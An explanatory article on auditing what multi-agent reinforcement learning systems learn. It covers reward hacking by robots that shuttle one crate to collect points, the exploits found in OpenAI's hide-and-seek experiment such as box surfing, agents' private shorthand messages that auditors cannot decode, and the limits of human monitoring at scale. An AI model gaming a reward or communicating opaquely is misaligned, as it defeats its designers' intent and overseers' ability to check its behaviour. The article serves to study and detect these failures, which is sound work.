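# Automated auditing of behaviour that AI agents learn together

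## What it means to audit behaviour that agents learn together

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and gradually shifts toward actions that score higher. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once in a shared environment, and each affects the others' results. Researchers have used the method for board games, video games, warehouse robots, driving and electronic markets. Sometimes the programs learn something their designers did not intend. Auditing means finding out what the programs have learned, and automated auditing uses software to do part of this work.

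### Two robots in a warehouse

In an invented example, two robots, A and B, share a small simulated warehouse with crates on shelves and a loading bay at one end. A robot earns one point for each crate it delivers to the bay. Nobody programs the routes. At first both robots move at random, and occasionally one happens to carry a crate into the bay. The training procedure then makes the choices that earned the point slightly more likely. After many thousands of repetitions, the robots deliver crates with some skill.

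The standard vocabulary fits this case fairly well. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the agent is strictly the decision-maker and the robot is what it controls, though the two words can be used interchangeably when each robot has one agent. An agent may be a small neural network, as here, or a language model with tools, whose actions are messages, commands and calls to other software. An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

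Rewards are numbers, and training adjusts agents to increase the expected return, which is the expected sum of their rewards over time. Designers usually discount later rewards, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. Raising γ from near 0 to near 1 shifts agents from taking immediate rewards to accepting long detours for later ones.

An episode is one complete run, from the starting positions to the end of the shift. A trajectory is the full record of an episode, with every observation, action, message and reward. Researchers also use "rollout", "session" or "transcript" to mean much the same thing.

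Two robots also have a joint action, which is the combination of what both do at one moment. If each can move in four directions, pick up a crate or do nothing, each has six actions and the pair has 36 joint actions. The environment responds to the combination. A robot can enter an aisle from the north or the south without harm, but if A enters from one end while B enters from the other, they block each other. An examiner who looked at either robot alone would find nothing wrong with its choice. A *joint policy* is the rule that produces these combinations. *FairTest* (2026) defines it as a mapping that selects a joint action for every joint state of the team.

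In multi-agent training, both policies change at the same time. B is part of A's environment, so that environment keeps changing as A learns. Suppose A takes the left aisle because B usually takes the right one. If B starts taking the left aisle more often, A's habit no longer works well, so A adjusts, and B then has to adjust to A's change. Albrecht and colleagues call this non-stationarity and note that it can produce cycles and instability.

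### Three kinds of training bug

A training bug is a fault in the environment, the reward, the scoring program or the learning process that makes agents learn something the designers did not intend. It helps to separate three kinds, because each needs a different repair.

In an **environment fault**, the simulator is wrong. Suppose it fails to check for collisions at the corner of one shelf, so a robot can drive through it. The reward rule is sound and the learning works well, so the robots find the gap and send all their traffic through it. In a real warehouse they would crash. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists examples from simulated communication networks, such as queues that do not empty between episodes, movement updates that run twice per step, and throughput figures that count the data offered instead of the data delivered. Bista advises running a few simple scripted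 policies (random, idle, greedy, deliberately bad) before any training. If those policies get impossible scores, the simulator is wrong.

**A badly designed reward** can be earned without doing the intended task. Suppose a designer wants to give a robot one point per delivery, but writes the rule as "one point each time a crate crosses into the bay". The robot learns to carry the same crate out and back in to collect more points. The simulator is working correctly, and the mistake is in the reward rule. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) classifies real faults found in developers' questions on Stack Exchange and in code projects on GitHub, and one of its categories is a reward function that does not account for everything the agent might do.

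**A failure to learn.** The robots can learn to behave poorly even when the simulator and the reward rule are sound. Training may have stopped too early, or every episode may have started from the same positions, so that the robots never saw most of the warehouse. Thomas and colleagues classify both mistakes as problems with the training process, separate from faults in the reward.

When agents learn together there is a further way to fail, which Albrecht and colleagues illustrate with a classic game called Stag Hunt. Its payoffs carry over to the warehouse. Say there are heavy crates that only two robots can lift, and small ones that either can carry alone:

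| | B goes to the heavy crates | B fetches small crates |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the heavy crates** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 0, B earns 3 |
| **A fetches small crates** | A earns 3, B earns 0 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

The best outcome for both is to lift heavy crates together. But early in training B acts mostly at random. If B goes to the heavy crates half the time, A earns 2 on average by going there (half of 4) and 2.5 by fetching small ones (halfway between 3 and 2). So A shifts toward small crates. That makes the heavy ones an even worse choice for B, which shifts the same way. Going to the heavy crates earns more only if the partner does so more than two thirds of the time, and the pair may never reach that point. Although each robot has responded sensibly to the other, both end up earning half of what they could.

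The three kinds overlap. When a reward is so rare that random movement almost never reaches it, Thomas and colleagues class this as a reward fault, while Bista treats it as a failure of exploration. A designer could also fix the out-and-in trick by changing the simulator so that crates vanish on delivery. The labels describe where something went wrong and where a repair might go, which is often hard to tell from the behaviour alone.

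### Why a rising reward is not enough

Carrying one crate in and out of the bay is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which the designer writes down to approximate it. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

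To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pair of robots working as intended delivers 20 crates in an episode and earns 20 points, while a pair that shuttles delivers 2 crates and earns 180 points. Shuttling raises the proxy return (points) ninefold and cuts the true return (crates delivered) by 90%.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than some base policy. The shuttling robots deliver 2 crates, so they are hacking if the base policy is a hand-written routine that delivers 12, but not if it is random driving that delivers none. The definition is precise, but someone has to choose a sensible base policy.

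Specifying the reward carefully does not solve the problem in general. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, across all policies that choose actions by probabilities, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives the same score whatever the agent does, so an agent cannot learn from it. The proof concerns which policies exist, and training may not find the bad ones, but a designer usually cannot rule them out by argument.

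During training, a designer normally looks at the reward curve, which plots average reward per episode against training time. For the shuttling robots this curve rises steeply, because training strengthens whatever earns reward, including a bug that earns it, and the curve plots the number that the bug inflates. The curve also rises when robots use the gap in the shelf, because the shortcut means more deliveries per shift. Even the robots that ignore heavy crates produce a curve that looks normal, climbing from the level of random driving and flattening out at 2 points each. Only somebody who already knows that 4 points were possible would see a problem.

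*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the same problem in training a single language model to answer questions by searching. The reward was a weighted sum of points for a correct answer and points for good conduct, such as citing what the search returned. The model earned the conduct points even when its answer was wrong, so it could collect these easier points and neglect correctness. Verma judges that changing the weights only moves such a hack somewhere else, because the fault is in adding the parts together, and that the failure looks like success until someone measures accuracy separately.

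Measuring the task separately from the reward is an obvious and good remedy. Bista recommends plotting each component of the reward on its own, alongside task measures that aren't part of the reward, and checking how closely reward and task measures correlate across episodes. In the warehouse, a count of distinct crates delivered would reveal the shuttling at once. But somebody has to think of that count, and a designer who had foreseen the shuttling would probably have fixed the reward rule in the first place. Bista also notes that correlation can mislead, because reward and purpose may match in ordinary conditions and diverge in unusual ones.

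### A shared reward hides who did what

So far each robot has earned its own points. Designers often reward the team instead, giving both robots a point whenever either delivers a crate. This encourages cooperation but hides how much each robot contributed. Thirty team points may mean that each robot delivered 15 crates, or that A delivered all 30 while B did nothing. Bista lists idle teammates among the common failures of multi-agent training.

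The lost information affects the agents' learning as well as the people observing them. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of three robots that try to collect an item at the same moment. Two of them are strong enough to collect it together, but the third is too weak to help. All three receive the reward, so training reinforces the third robot's useless action along with the useful ones. This difficulty is called multi-agent credit assignment.

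Separate rewards help only in part. Even if the weak robot received no reward, the two strong ones would still have to work out that their success depended on each other and not on the third. A tally of deliveries has the same limit. If A delivered 30 crates because B kept the aisle clear, the tally credits all 30 to A. Measuring B's contribution requires estimating how many crates the pair would have delivered if B had done nothing. Difference rewards, an established technique, quantify this kind of contribution by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome under some default action. Albrecht and colleagues caution that it is often unclear what the default should be, or whether a suitable one exists. Even doing nothing can affect the outcome, because a robot that stands idle in the middle of an aisle is an obstacle.

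### Tests and audits

A test checks a condition that somebody fixed beforehand, such as whether a robot ever passes through a shelf or whether its battery charge stays between zero and full. Bista gives a short program of this type for a simulated network, which reports a violation if, for instance, it counts more users served than exist. Tests need few resources, they run the same way every time, and a failed one is usually easy to interpret.

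An audit is a systematic examination of behaviour for faults, including faults that nobody listed beforehand. The auditor may be a person, a program or an AI model. A battery check will pass the shuttling robots every time, whereas an auditor who reads through their trajectories has at least a chance of noticing that one crate has entered the bay ninety times. Among Bista's suggestions the nearest to an audit is to look at the trajectories of the highest-scoring episodes, which is a sensible place to look for a hack and a poor place to look for a failure to learn. (Usage varies. Bista also applies the word "audit" to the correlation check described above, which by this distinction is a test, since someone picks the measures in advance.)

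Because an audit is open-ended, finding nothing is harder to interpret than passing a test, which checks a specific question. There may be no fault, or the auditor may have missed it. Telling these apart requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which faults are present, and nobody has that in ordinary training. Once an audit has exposed a fault such as the crate trick, anyone can write a test for it.

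### What an auditor can look at

Video is the most familiar material. A recording of the simulated warehouse shows where the robots go, and a viewer would spot the shuttling within a minute. But it does not show what each robot could observe when it made a choice.

Action logs are more exact than video, but they need some care because many systems place a safety layer between the policy and the machine. The policy may propose driving forward while the layer makes the robot brake. Bista therefore insists on recording both the proposed action and the executed one. An auditor who sees only the executed actions might wrongly conclude that the policy has learned to be cautious.

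When language models communicate, they write messages in ordinary sentences. Small networks may develop their own signals, which are strings of numbers with no dictionary. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) therefore treat decoding such signals as a problem separate from monitoring a conversation, and harder.

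Language models can also write out their reasoning before they act. Bista warns that this text can be long, fluent and wrong, so an auditor who uses it to explain the agent's behaviour still has to compare it with what the agent did.

Finally, auditors can examine internal activations, the numbers a network produces as it computes. Poupart and colleagues argue for reading these directly in trained agents, without redesigning the agents to be simple. One method is the linear probe, a very simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the other robot is blocking the aisle. Poupart and colleagues concede that such methods can create illusions of understanding, and that there is usually no known correct explanation to check the results against.

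With two robots and a handful of recordings, a person can see that something is off by watching, without automated tools. Poupart and colleagues observe that as the number of agents grows, it becomes harder to follow what they learn by watching their policies, and automated methods become necessary. This raises the questions of why human observation stops working and what can replace it.

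## Hide-and-seek: training bugs that people found by watching

In September 2019, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI published *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, which describes an experiment in which small neural networks learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The researchers wanted to know whether competition between two teams would lead agents to use objects as tools without being directly rewarded for it, and it did. The agents also learned to exploit several faults in the simulator, and people could recognise these exploits from recordings without automated help.

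### The game

Each episode lasts 240 time steps. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms that the program lays out at random. An agent can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

For the first 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. If the hiders stay out of sight for 108 of the 144 steps, they score 108 − 36 = 72 and the seekers score −72. An agent that goes too far outside the play area loses 10 points.

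The agents aren't directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps. They trained by self-play: the two teams learned by playing each other, with no human opponents or demonstrations. As in the warehouse, each side has to keep adapting to the other. This produces a series of challenges that nobody designed, which Baker and colleagues call an autocurriculum.

### Six stages of strategy

Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages, each of which gave the opposing team a new problem:

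| Stage | Episodes so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2 | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter |
| 3 | About 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in |
| 4 | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
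| 5 | About 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the shelter ("box surfing") |
| 6 | About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The count for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. All of these numbers are approximate. In one measurement with the team's default settings, agents reached the fourth stage after 132.3 million episodes, compared with 110 million in the table.

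Progress also depended on how much data went into each training update. OpenAI reports in its post about the experiment that runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the fourth stage in the episodes allotted. A designer who checked the environment with a small training run would have seen running, chasing and perhaps some shelters, and would have had no reason to suspect the later exploits.

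### How box surfing works

By the fourth stage, the hiders seemed to have won. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, and the hiders had locked both ramps at the edge of the arena, far from the shelter. Baker and colleagues originally believed this would be the final stage.

But locking a ramp only stops the other team from moving it, so a seeker can still climb it. The seekers, who had previously brought ramps to the boxes, learned to bring a box to the locked ramp. A seeker then walks up the ramp, steps onto the box, grabs it, and moves. The box slides across the floor with the seeker on top, until the seeker is close enough to look or jump over the shelter wall.

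A person standing on a crate cannot do this. To go forward, they have to push backward on the crate with their feet. If they are also holding on to it, the pull of their hands cancels that push and the crate stays where it is. The simulated agents' movement action instead applies a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground. No other object receives the equal and opposite push that real physics requires.

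In the simplest case, let F be the force, m and M the masses of the agent and the box, and f the friction between the box and the floor. While the agent grips the box, the two accelerate together at (F − f)/(m + M), so the box slides whenever F is larger than f. The same shortcut is harmless when an agent is on the floor, because the result looks like ordinary walking. It becomes a fault only when an agent stands on something it can also hold.

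In a 2020 post about such exploits, DeepMind argues that the underlying problem is more the designers' incorrect assumptions about the simulated physics than the bug itself. Box surfing fits this explanation. Every part of the simulator worked as programmed, but the programmers had assumed that a locked ramp was useless and that an agent on top of a box could not propel it. The exploit required both assumptions to be wrong.

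According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and fort-building, and none of the first four stages surprised them, but a later one did. Bowen Baker, who led the project, told the magazine that they were "not expecting that to happen, but it was exciting when it did".

His excitement raises the question of whether box surfing was a bug at all. Baker and colleagues present it as the fifth stage of emergent tool use, and later in the same paper they list it among the ways agents exploit small inaccuracies in the design of the environment. Both descriptions seem fair. The seekers did find the hiders, so the reward rule worked, and by the classification used earlier this is an environment fault. A researcher who wants inventive agents may welcome it, but it would be a problem for someone who wanted to transfer the policy to real robots, because a real robot could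 not move a crate while standing on it. A person watching the recording therefore still has to decide whether the behaviour matters.

The movement rule was there from the beginning, but the seekers took some 380 million episodes to learn to use it, about 270 million of them after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. Watching can only reveal faults that agents have already learned to use, so even a careful viewer of recordings from the first 300 million episodes would have found no box surfing.

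### Other exploits on video

OpenAI's post also has a section on surprising behaviours, illustrated with short videos. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of reward hacks and similar exploits, reproduces their captions. The section shows three exploits besides box surfing.

When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. This presumably worked because a hider with unlimited room to run could keep the box between itself and the seekers, stay out of sight and collect +1 at every step. The penalty described above fixed this by changing the reward, although the fault was arguably in the environment, which let agents leave.

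Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the play area by exploiting the simulator's contact physics, the rules that stop solid objects from passing through one another. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, adds that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. This is an even better defence than locking the ramps, because seekers cannot climb a ramp that has been removed.

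In the last exploit, a seeker could launch itself upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The caption does not explain the mechanism, but a 2013 case on the same list may be related. Simulated creatures sank slightly into the floor between two time steps, before the program had detected a collision, and the force that pushed them out gave them extra energy. A ramp wedged against a wall could plausibly produce a similar push.

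The captions give no fix for either ramp exploit. In a simpler variant of the game, Baker and colleagues extended the penalty to taking objects outside, which would discourage agents from pushing a ramp out of the world. That penalty would not prevent launching, which happens inside the arena and needs a change to the physics.

### Why people could see these at a glance

All four exploits look wrong even to someone who has never read the rules of the game. An agent glides across a room on a box that nobody is pushing. Another runs off the edge of the arena with a box and does not come back. A ramp disappears, and an agent that should be walking shoots into the air. Viewers can spot these exploits because the simulator was meant to imitate everyday physics, and they already know how boxes and bodies move.

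The setting also made the exploits easier to spot. There were at most six agents and eleven movable objects, and they all fit into one picture. The teams had different colours, and Quanta Magazine reports that the programmers drew the agents as jelly-like figures with oversized heads partly to make them easy to observe. Each exploit happens within a single episode, and the viewer does not need to compare recordings or work out what an agent knew at the time.

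A failure to learn is harder to spot by watching. The warehouse robots described earlier never try the heavy crates, yet they look sensible in every recording. Similarly, if the hiders had settled for a mediocre shelter when a better one was possible, they would still have looked competent. The exploits that people noticed are therefore probably a biased sample that overrepresents spectacular faults. Without ground truth, nobody can say how many faults the viewers missed.

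Finding a bug this way also depended on someone watching a recording in which it appeared. Baker told Benson that around 4,000 games ran in parallel and that the whole experiment finished within five days. Nearly 500 million games in that time is more than 1,100 per second, so people can have watched only a tiny fraction of them. That is enough to find a habit that appears in most games, as box surfing did at its height, but much less reliable for finding one that appears "in rare cases".

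### What the team measured

Baker and colleagues used more than video. They warn that a team's reward, the obvious number to track, does not directly reflect the discovery of a new skill. Because one team's gain is the other's loss, the reward measures only how the two compare. Suppose the hiders are scoring 72 per episode, as in the example above. If the seekers then learn to use ramps while the hiders learn to build faster, the score may stay at 72, just as it would if neither team had learned anything.

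OpenAI considers two alternatives in its post. Ratings such as Elo, which ranks chess players by their results against one another, can show more reliably whether a policy beats its earlier versions. They do not show whether it wins through a new strategy or better execution of an old one. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because a seeker's rating rises whether it has found a bug in the simulated physics or become better at searching.

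The other option is to measure what happens to the objects. The team recorded the maximum movement of the boxes and ramps, and how many of them the agents locked. These figures track the stages fairly well. For instance, once the hiders begin to build shelters, they move the boxes more during the preparation phase and lock more of them. When they learn ramp defence, they do the same with the ramps. An engineer who saw a jump in one of these curves would know roughly which part of training to review in the recordings.

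But the statistics cannot replace the recordings. OpenAI gives the example that a measure of absolute movement does not show the direction in which an agent moved an object. This measure would also miss the difference that matters most for box surfing. It would be six metres whether a seeker dragged a box that far along the floor or rode on top of it. A more specific statistic, such as the number of steps an agent spends gripping a box while standing on it, would separate the two cases, and it is easy to program for someone who has already seen box surfing.

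### Intelligence tests instead of watching

Baker and colleagues predicted in 2019 that evaluating progress by qualitative observation would become intractable as environments grow and learning becomes more open-ended. Their experiment had at most six agents, and they gave no measurement of where the limit might lie. Their study still depended on observation in important places. For example, the claim that hide-and-seek produces more human-like behaviour than other training methods do rests on people looking at what the agents did with the boxes.

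The researchers proposed a set of targeted intelligence tests as a replacement. Each test is a small task that uses the same kinds of objects and actions as the game and targets a capability they thought agents might eventually acquire. They took agents trained in hide-and-seek, trained them further on each task, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited. If hide-and-seek had taught something general, its agents should learn the new tasks faster or end up performing better.

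| Test | What the agent must do | Agents from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch from a fixed position and predict how many objects went left or right | Slightly worse than count-based agents |
| Lock and Return | Find a box in an unknown layout, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both groups |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in the right order, which the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both groups |
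| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both groups |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter from boxes around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five tests. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were entangled in the network, which made it hard for training to reuse one of them in a new setting. Igor Mordatch, another member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether the agents organised their knowledge as humans do.

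The shelter result is the most informative one for auditing because, unusually, the right answer was known independently of the test. The hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters, and anyone could see this on video. OpenAI says its team knew from watching the agents that they could move objects precisely enough to build a shelter. Yet the agents did no better than beginners on the shelter test, so the test failed to detect a skill they had. A low score on one of the other tests is therefore hard to interpret, since the agents may lack the skill or may only be unable to use it outside the game.

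### Could such tests have found box surfing?

The test scores would almost certainly not have revealed box surfing. The designers chose the tests by listing capabilities they expected, such as memory, navigation and construction, and nobody expected box surfing. It was also unlikely to turn up by accident, because every test involves a single agent, with no hiders to reach and no shelter to look into. Only Sequential Lock has ramps, and an agent cannot get on top of a box without one.

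Sequential Lock is therefore the only test in which an agent might have surfed. If an agent had surfed, and riding a box had helped it move between the rooms, it would have locked the boxes sooner and scored higher. A researcher would have taken the higher score as evidence of good memory and navigation, and would have had to watch the recording to learn that surfing had contributed.

Baker and colleagues proposed the tests to measure progress, not to find faults. Automated checks of simple physical limits, which hold in any sensible simulation of a room, would have worked better for some of the exploits. A rule that every object must stay inside the arena catches the vanishing ramps and the hider that runs away with a box. A limit on upward speed would probably catch the launching seekers. An engineer can write such rules without foreseeing any particular trick, and a computer can apply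 them to every episode, including the rare ones that nobody watches.

Box surfing would pass all of these checks. The box stays on the floor and inside the arena, the seeker is no higher than the box and the ramp allow, and neither has to move unusually fast. Box surfing breaks the rule that an agent should not be able to propel itself without something to push against. But the simulator's normal way of moving agents breaks this rule too, so a general check would raise an alarm whenever an agent moved. A useful check would have to single out agents that propel themselves while standing on a box they are holding, and in 2019 the researchers learned that this was possible from the seekers' behaviour.

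## Why watching fails as agents and actions multiply

People could spot the hide-and-seek exploits because a few agents played short games in one small arena. With more agents, more possible actions and longer records, watching can fail for five separate reasons. The most obvious reason, the number of possible combinations, is also the weakest on its own.

### The number of combinations

If each agent has 10 possible actions, two agents have 10 × 10 = 100 joint actions and ten agents have 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A viewer who spent one second on each of the ten billion would need about 317 years. Relationships between agents multiply too, though more slowly. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six agents, the most that played hide-and-seek together, and 719,400 for 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

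A viewer, however, only has to see the joint actions that agents take, and a 240-step episode contains at most 240 of them. Trained agents also repeat themselves. Suppose that in some situation each of ten agents has a favourite action and takes it 90% of the time, independently of the others. At least eight of the ten will then take their favourite action 93% of the time. Only 3,736 of the ten billion possible joint actions fit that description, and most of them would look much the same on a recording.

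Real teams can be repetitive in this way. In *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained robots in a simulated warehouse and found that the high-scoring teams relied heavily on a single action. But in a foraging game, the better of two training methods produced the wider range of actions, so good training doesn't always narrow behaviour.

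A large action space is therefore not enough to defeat an observer. The joint actions that agents actually take must also differ in ways that matter, so that a few recordings cannot represent the rest. The harmful ones must also be hard to find, because there is too much material, they are rare, no single agent's record contains them, or they do not look harmful.

### Too much to read

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 6,400 trajectories from language models that were learning the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Each trajectory is about 50,000 tokens long, a token being the small unit of text that a language model processes. At 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, the total of about 320 million tokens is roughly 240 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need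 about two and a half hours to read one trajectory and 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, to read them all.

The estimate is rough because these records mix prose with commands and board positions, which people may skim or have to puzzle over. Even so, reading everything once at $20 an hour would cost $320,000, roughly ten times the overall training cost, which Yan and colleagues put at about $30,000.

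Measured reading times are similar. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes an audit of 20 trajectories from agents that search the web and write reports. Two annotators with master's degrees in computer science each checked all 20, covering about 155 actions and 286 claims per trajectory. One pass through the set took 25 to 50 person-hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per trajectory. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So careful people can check such records reliably, but they can only get through a few. These annotators had a fixed list of four checks, and an open-ended search for unknown faults would presumably take longer.

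Other teams have given part of the reading to a language model. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failed search agents, the average record has 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, and the researchers judged it prohibitively slow for people to read each one in full without guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore read every record first and proposed a few places where the error might lie. One of four human annotators then checked each proposal against the record and could correct, move or discard it. A person still makes the final judgement, but the proposals steer their attention, so they are less likely to find a mistake in a passage that the model did not flag.

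*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model for all the annotation, with a fresh copy reading each record in full. Software reads much faster than people do, but each page still costs money, and the budget covered only 96 records.

Summaries also save time, but they may omit the detail that reveals the fault. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from BenchGuard, a program that looks for errors in tests of AI agents. Adding the agents' full records raised the share of known errors that one model found from 83.3% to 91.7%. On a second test, where only summaries of the records were available, the benefit was inconsistent. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against summaries.

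### Rare behaviour

If reading everything takes too long, auditors can read a random sample instead. Whether this works depends on how often the behaviour occurs.

Let p be the share of runs that contain the behaviour. A randomly chosen run lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k runs in a sample lack it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The last column of the table uses the figure of two and a half hours per record.

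| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost certain | 9 | 23 hours |
| 10% | 65% | Almost certain | 29 | 73 hours |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 | 750 hours |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 | 7,500 hours |

If a behaviour occurs in a small fraction p of runs, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, that is about 3,000 runs. The same behaviour would have occurred about half a million times in the nearly 500 million games of hide-and-seek.

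The formula holds only if the viewer recognises the behaviour whenever it appears and the sample covers all of training, including late phases like the one in which box surfing appeared. If the viewer notices the behaviour only half the time, p is effectively halved and the required sample doubles to about 6,000.

Adding agents increases the number of possible joint actions, which can make a fault harder to see because the conditions for it become rarer. Suppose that a fault appears only when six agents all do something at the same step that each does 10% of the time. If their choices are independent, this happens at one step in a million, or in about one 240-step episode in 4,200. With only two agents, it would happen at one step in a hundred, and the fault would appear in most episodes.

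A rare combination of actions that earns extra reward tends to become common during training. Faults that stay rare are more likely to earn nothing or to depend on an unusual situation. Someone watching random samples will therefore catch reward-earning exploits more easily than accidents.

### Faults that lie between agents

Suppose ten robots work in a warehouse with 20 aisles, and each robot normally visits 12 of them in a shift. In one shift, no robot enters aisle 7, and the crates there stay on the shelf. Each robot's record looks fine, because it shows deliveries from 12 aisles, and on an ordinary day 40% of robots don't visit aisle 7.

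A viewer who read the ten records one at a time would find no robot misbehaving, because the fault appears only when the records are combined. If the robots chose their aisles independently, the chance of all ten missing aisle 7 would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The chance of all ten missing the same aisle, whichever it was, would be about 1 in 500. The robots have therefore probably learned to avoid aisle 7, perhaps because a jam there once reduced their reward.

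A map of all the robots' paths would show the empty aisle at once, but someone has to think of drawing it. Without an idea like that, an auditor can only compare agents with one another. At one minute per pair, comparing all pairs among 1,200 agents would take about 12,000 hours. Some faults involve three or more agents, and there are 287 million groups of three to compare.

One agent's record can also suggest a fault where there is none. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, pairs of hiders locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a hider working alone, so each hider in a pair locked, on average, about 63% as many as the lone hider. Someone watching just one of the pair might conclude that it was idling. Baker and colleagues had counts for whole teams, which allowed them to read the result as a sign that hiders divide the work.

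### Behaviour that nobody recognises

A viewer can watch the right recording and still miss the fault. Box surfing stood out because people know how boxes move, but few have comparable intuitions about a simulated electricity market or a negotiation among seven language models.

Observers who lack this intuition can err in both directions. Someone who watched a warehouse robot keep repeating one action would probably suspect that it had failed to learn, yet in the experiment by Khlifi and colleagues this repetition was typical of the teams that scored well. Conversely, a harmful strategy may look like ordinary competence.

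Private shorthand creates a similar problem. Two language-model agents might begin by writing "you take the north aisle, I'll take the south", then over many episodes shorten this to "N/S" and finally to "k". A reader cannot tell from the message alone whether "k" means splitting the aisles or blocking a third agent. Poupart and colleagues suggest that decoding the signals small networks invent may amount to finding patterns, or to spotting messages that the networks represent in similar ways. An auditor could then group related messages but still not know what they mean.

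An experiment by Yan and colleagues gives some idea of how hard it is to notice learned behaviour in text. They showed 32 volunteers pairs of 250-token excerpts from the Diplomacy records, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. The agents had changed during training, but the results imply that volunteers who received no hint about what to look for were right 48% of the time, which is no better than chance.

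However, the task was harsh, because an excerpt of that length is half a percent of a record and the volunteers spent only about ten minutes on ten questions. Yan and colleagues suspect that longer passages would help. The result is evidence against quickly sampling short fragments, but much weaker evidence about how an expert would do with a whole game to read.

### How many robots one person can supervise

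Robotics researchers have studied for decades how many machines one person can handle. They call this number fan-out, and a simple formula estimates it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably on its own. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand its situation and give it instructions. If each robot can run for 60 seconds alone and needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can handle 60/20 + 1 = 4 robots, a number called the fan-out, because the person can attend to three others while the first one works.

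In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people direct teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. They also lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with smaller teams. The best team size was between four and six.

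This limit arose because people got worse at choosing which robot to attend to as teams grew. The time they spent on each robot hardly changed. An auditor with many recordings has the same difficulty, since most of the skill lies in choosing which one to open.

The formula gave poor estimates, which rose with the size of the robot team used for the measurements. This was partly because people with few robots kept interrupting them, which shortened the neglect time. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) later found a somewhat higher limit in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*. They gave people four, eight or twelve robots for a simulated rescue mission. Performance improved from four to eight robots but fell from eight to twelve, which they consider consistent with a limit of eight to twelve robots for direct control.

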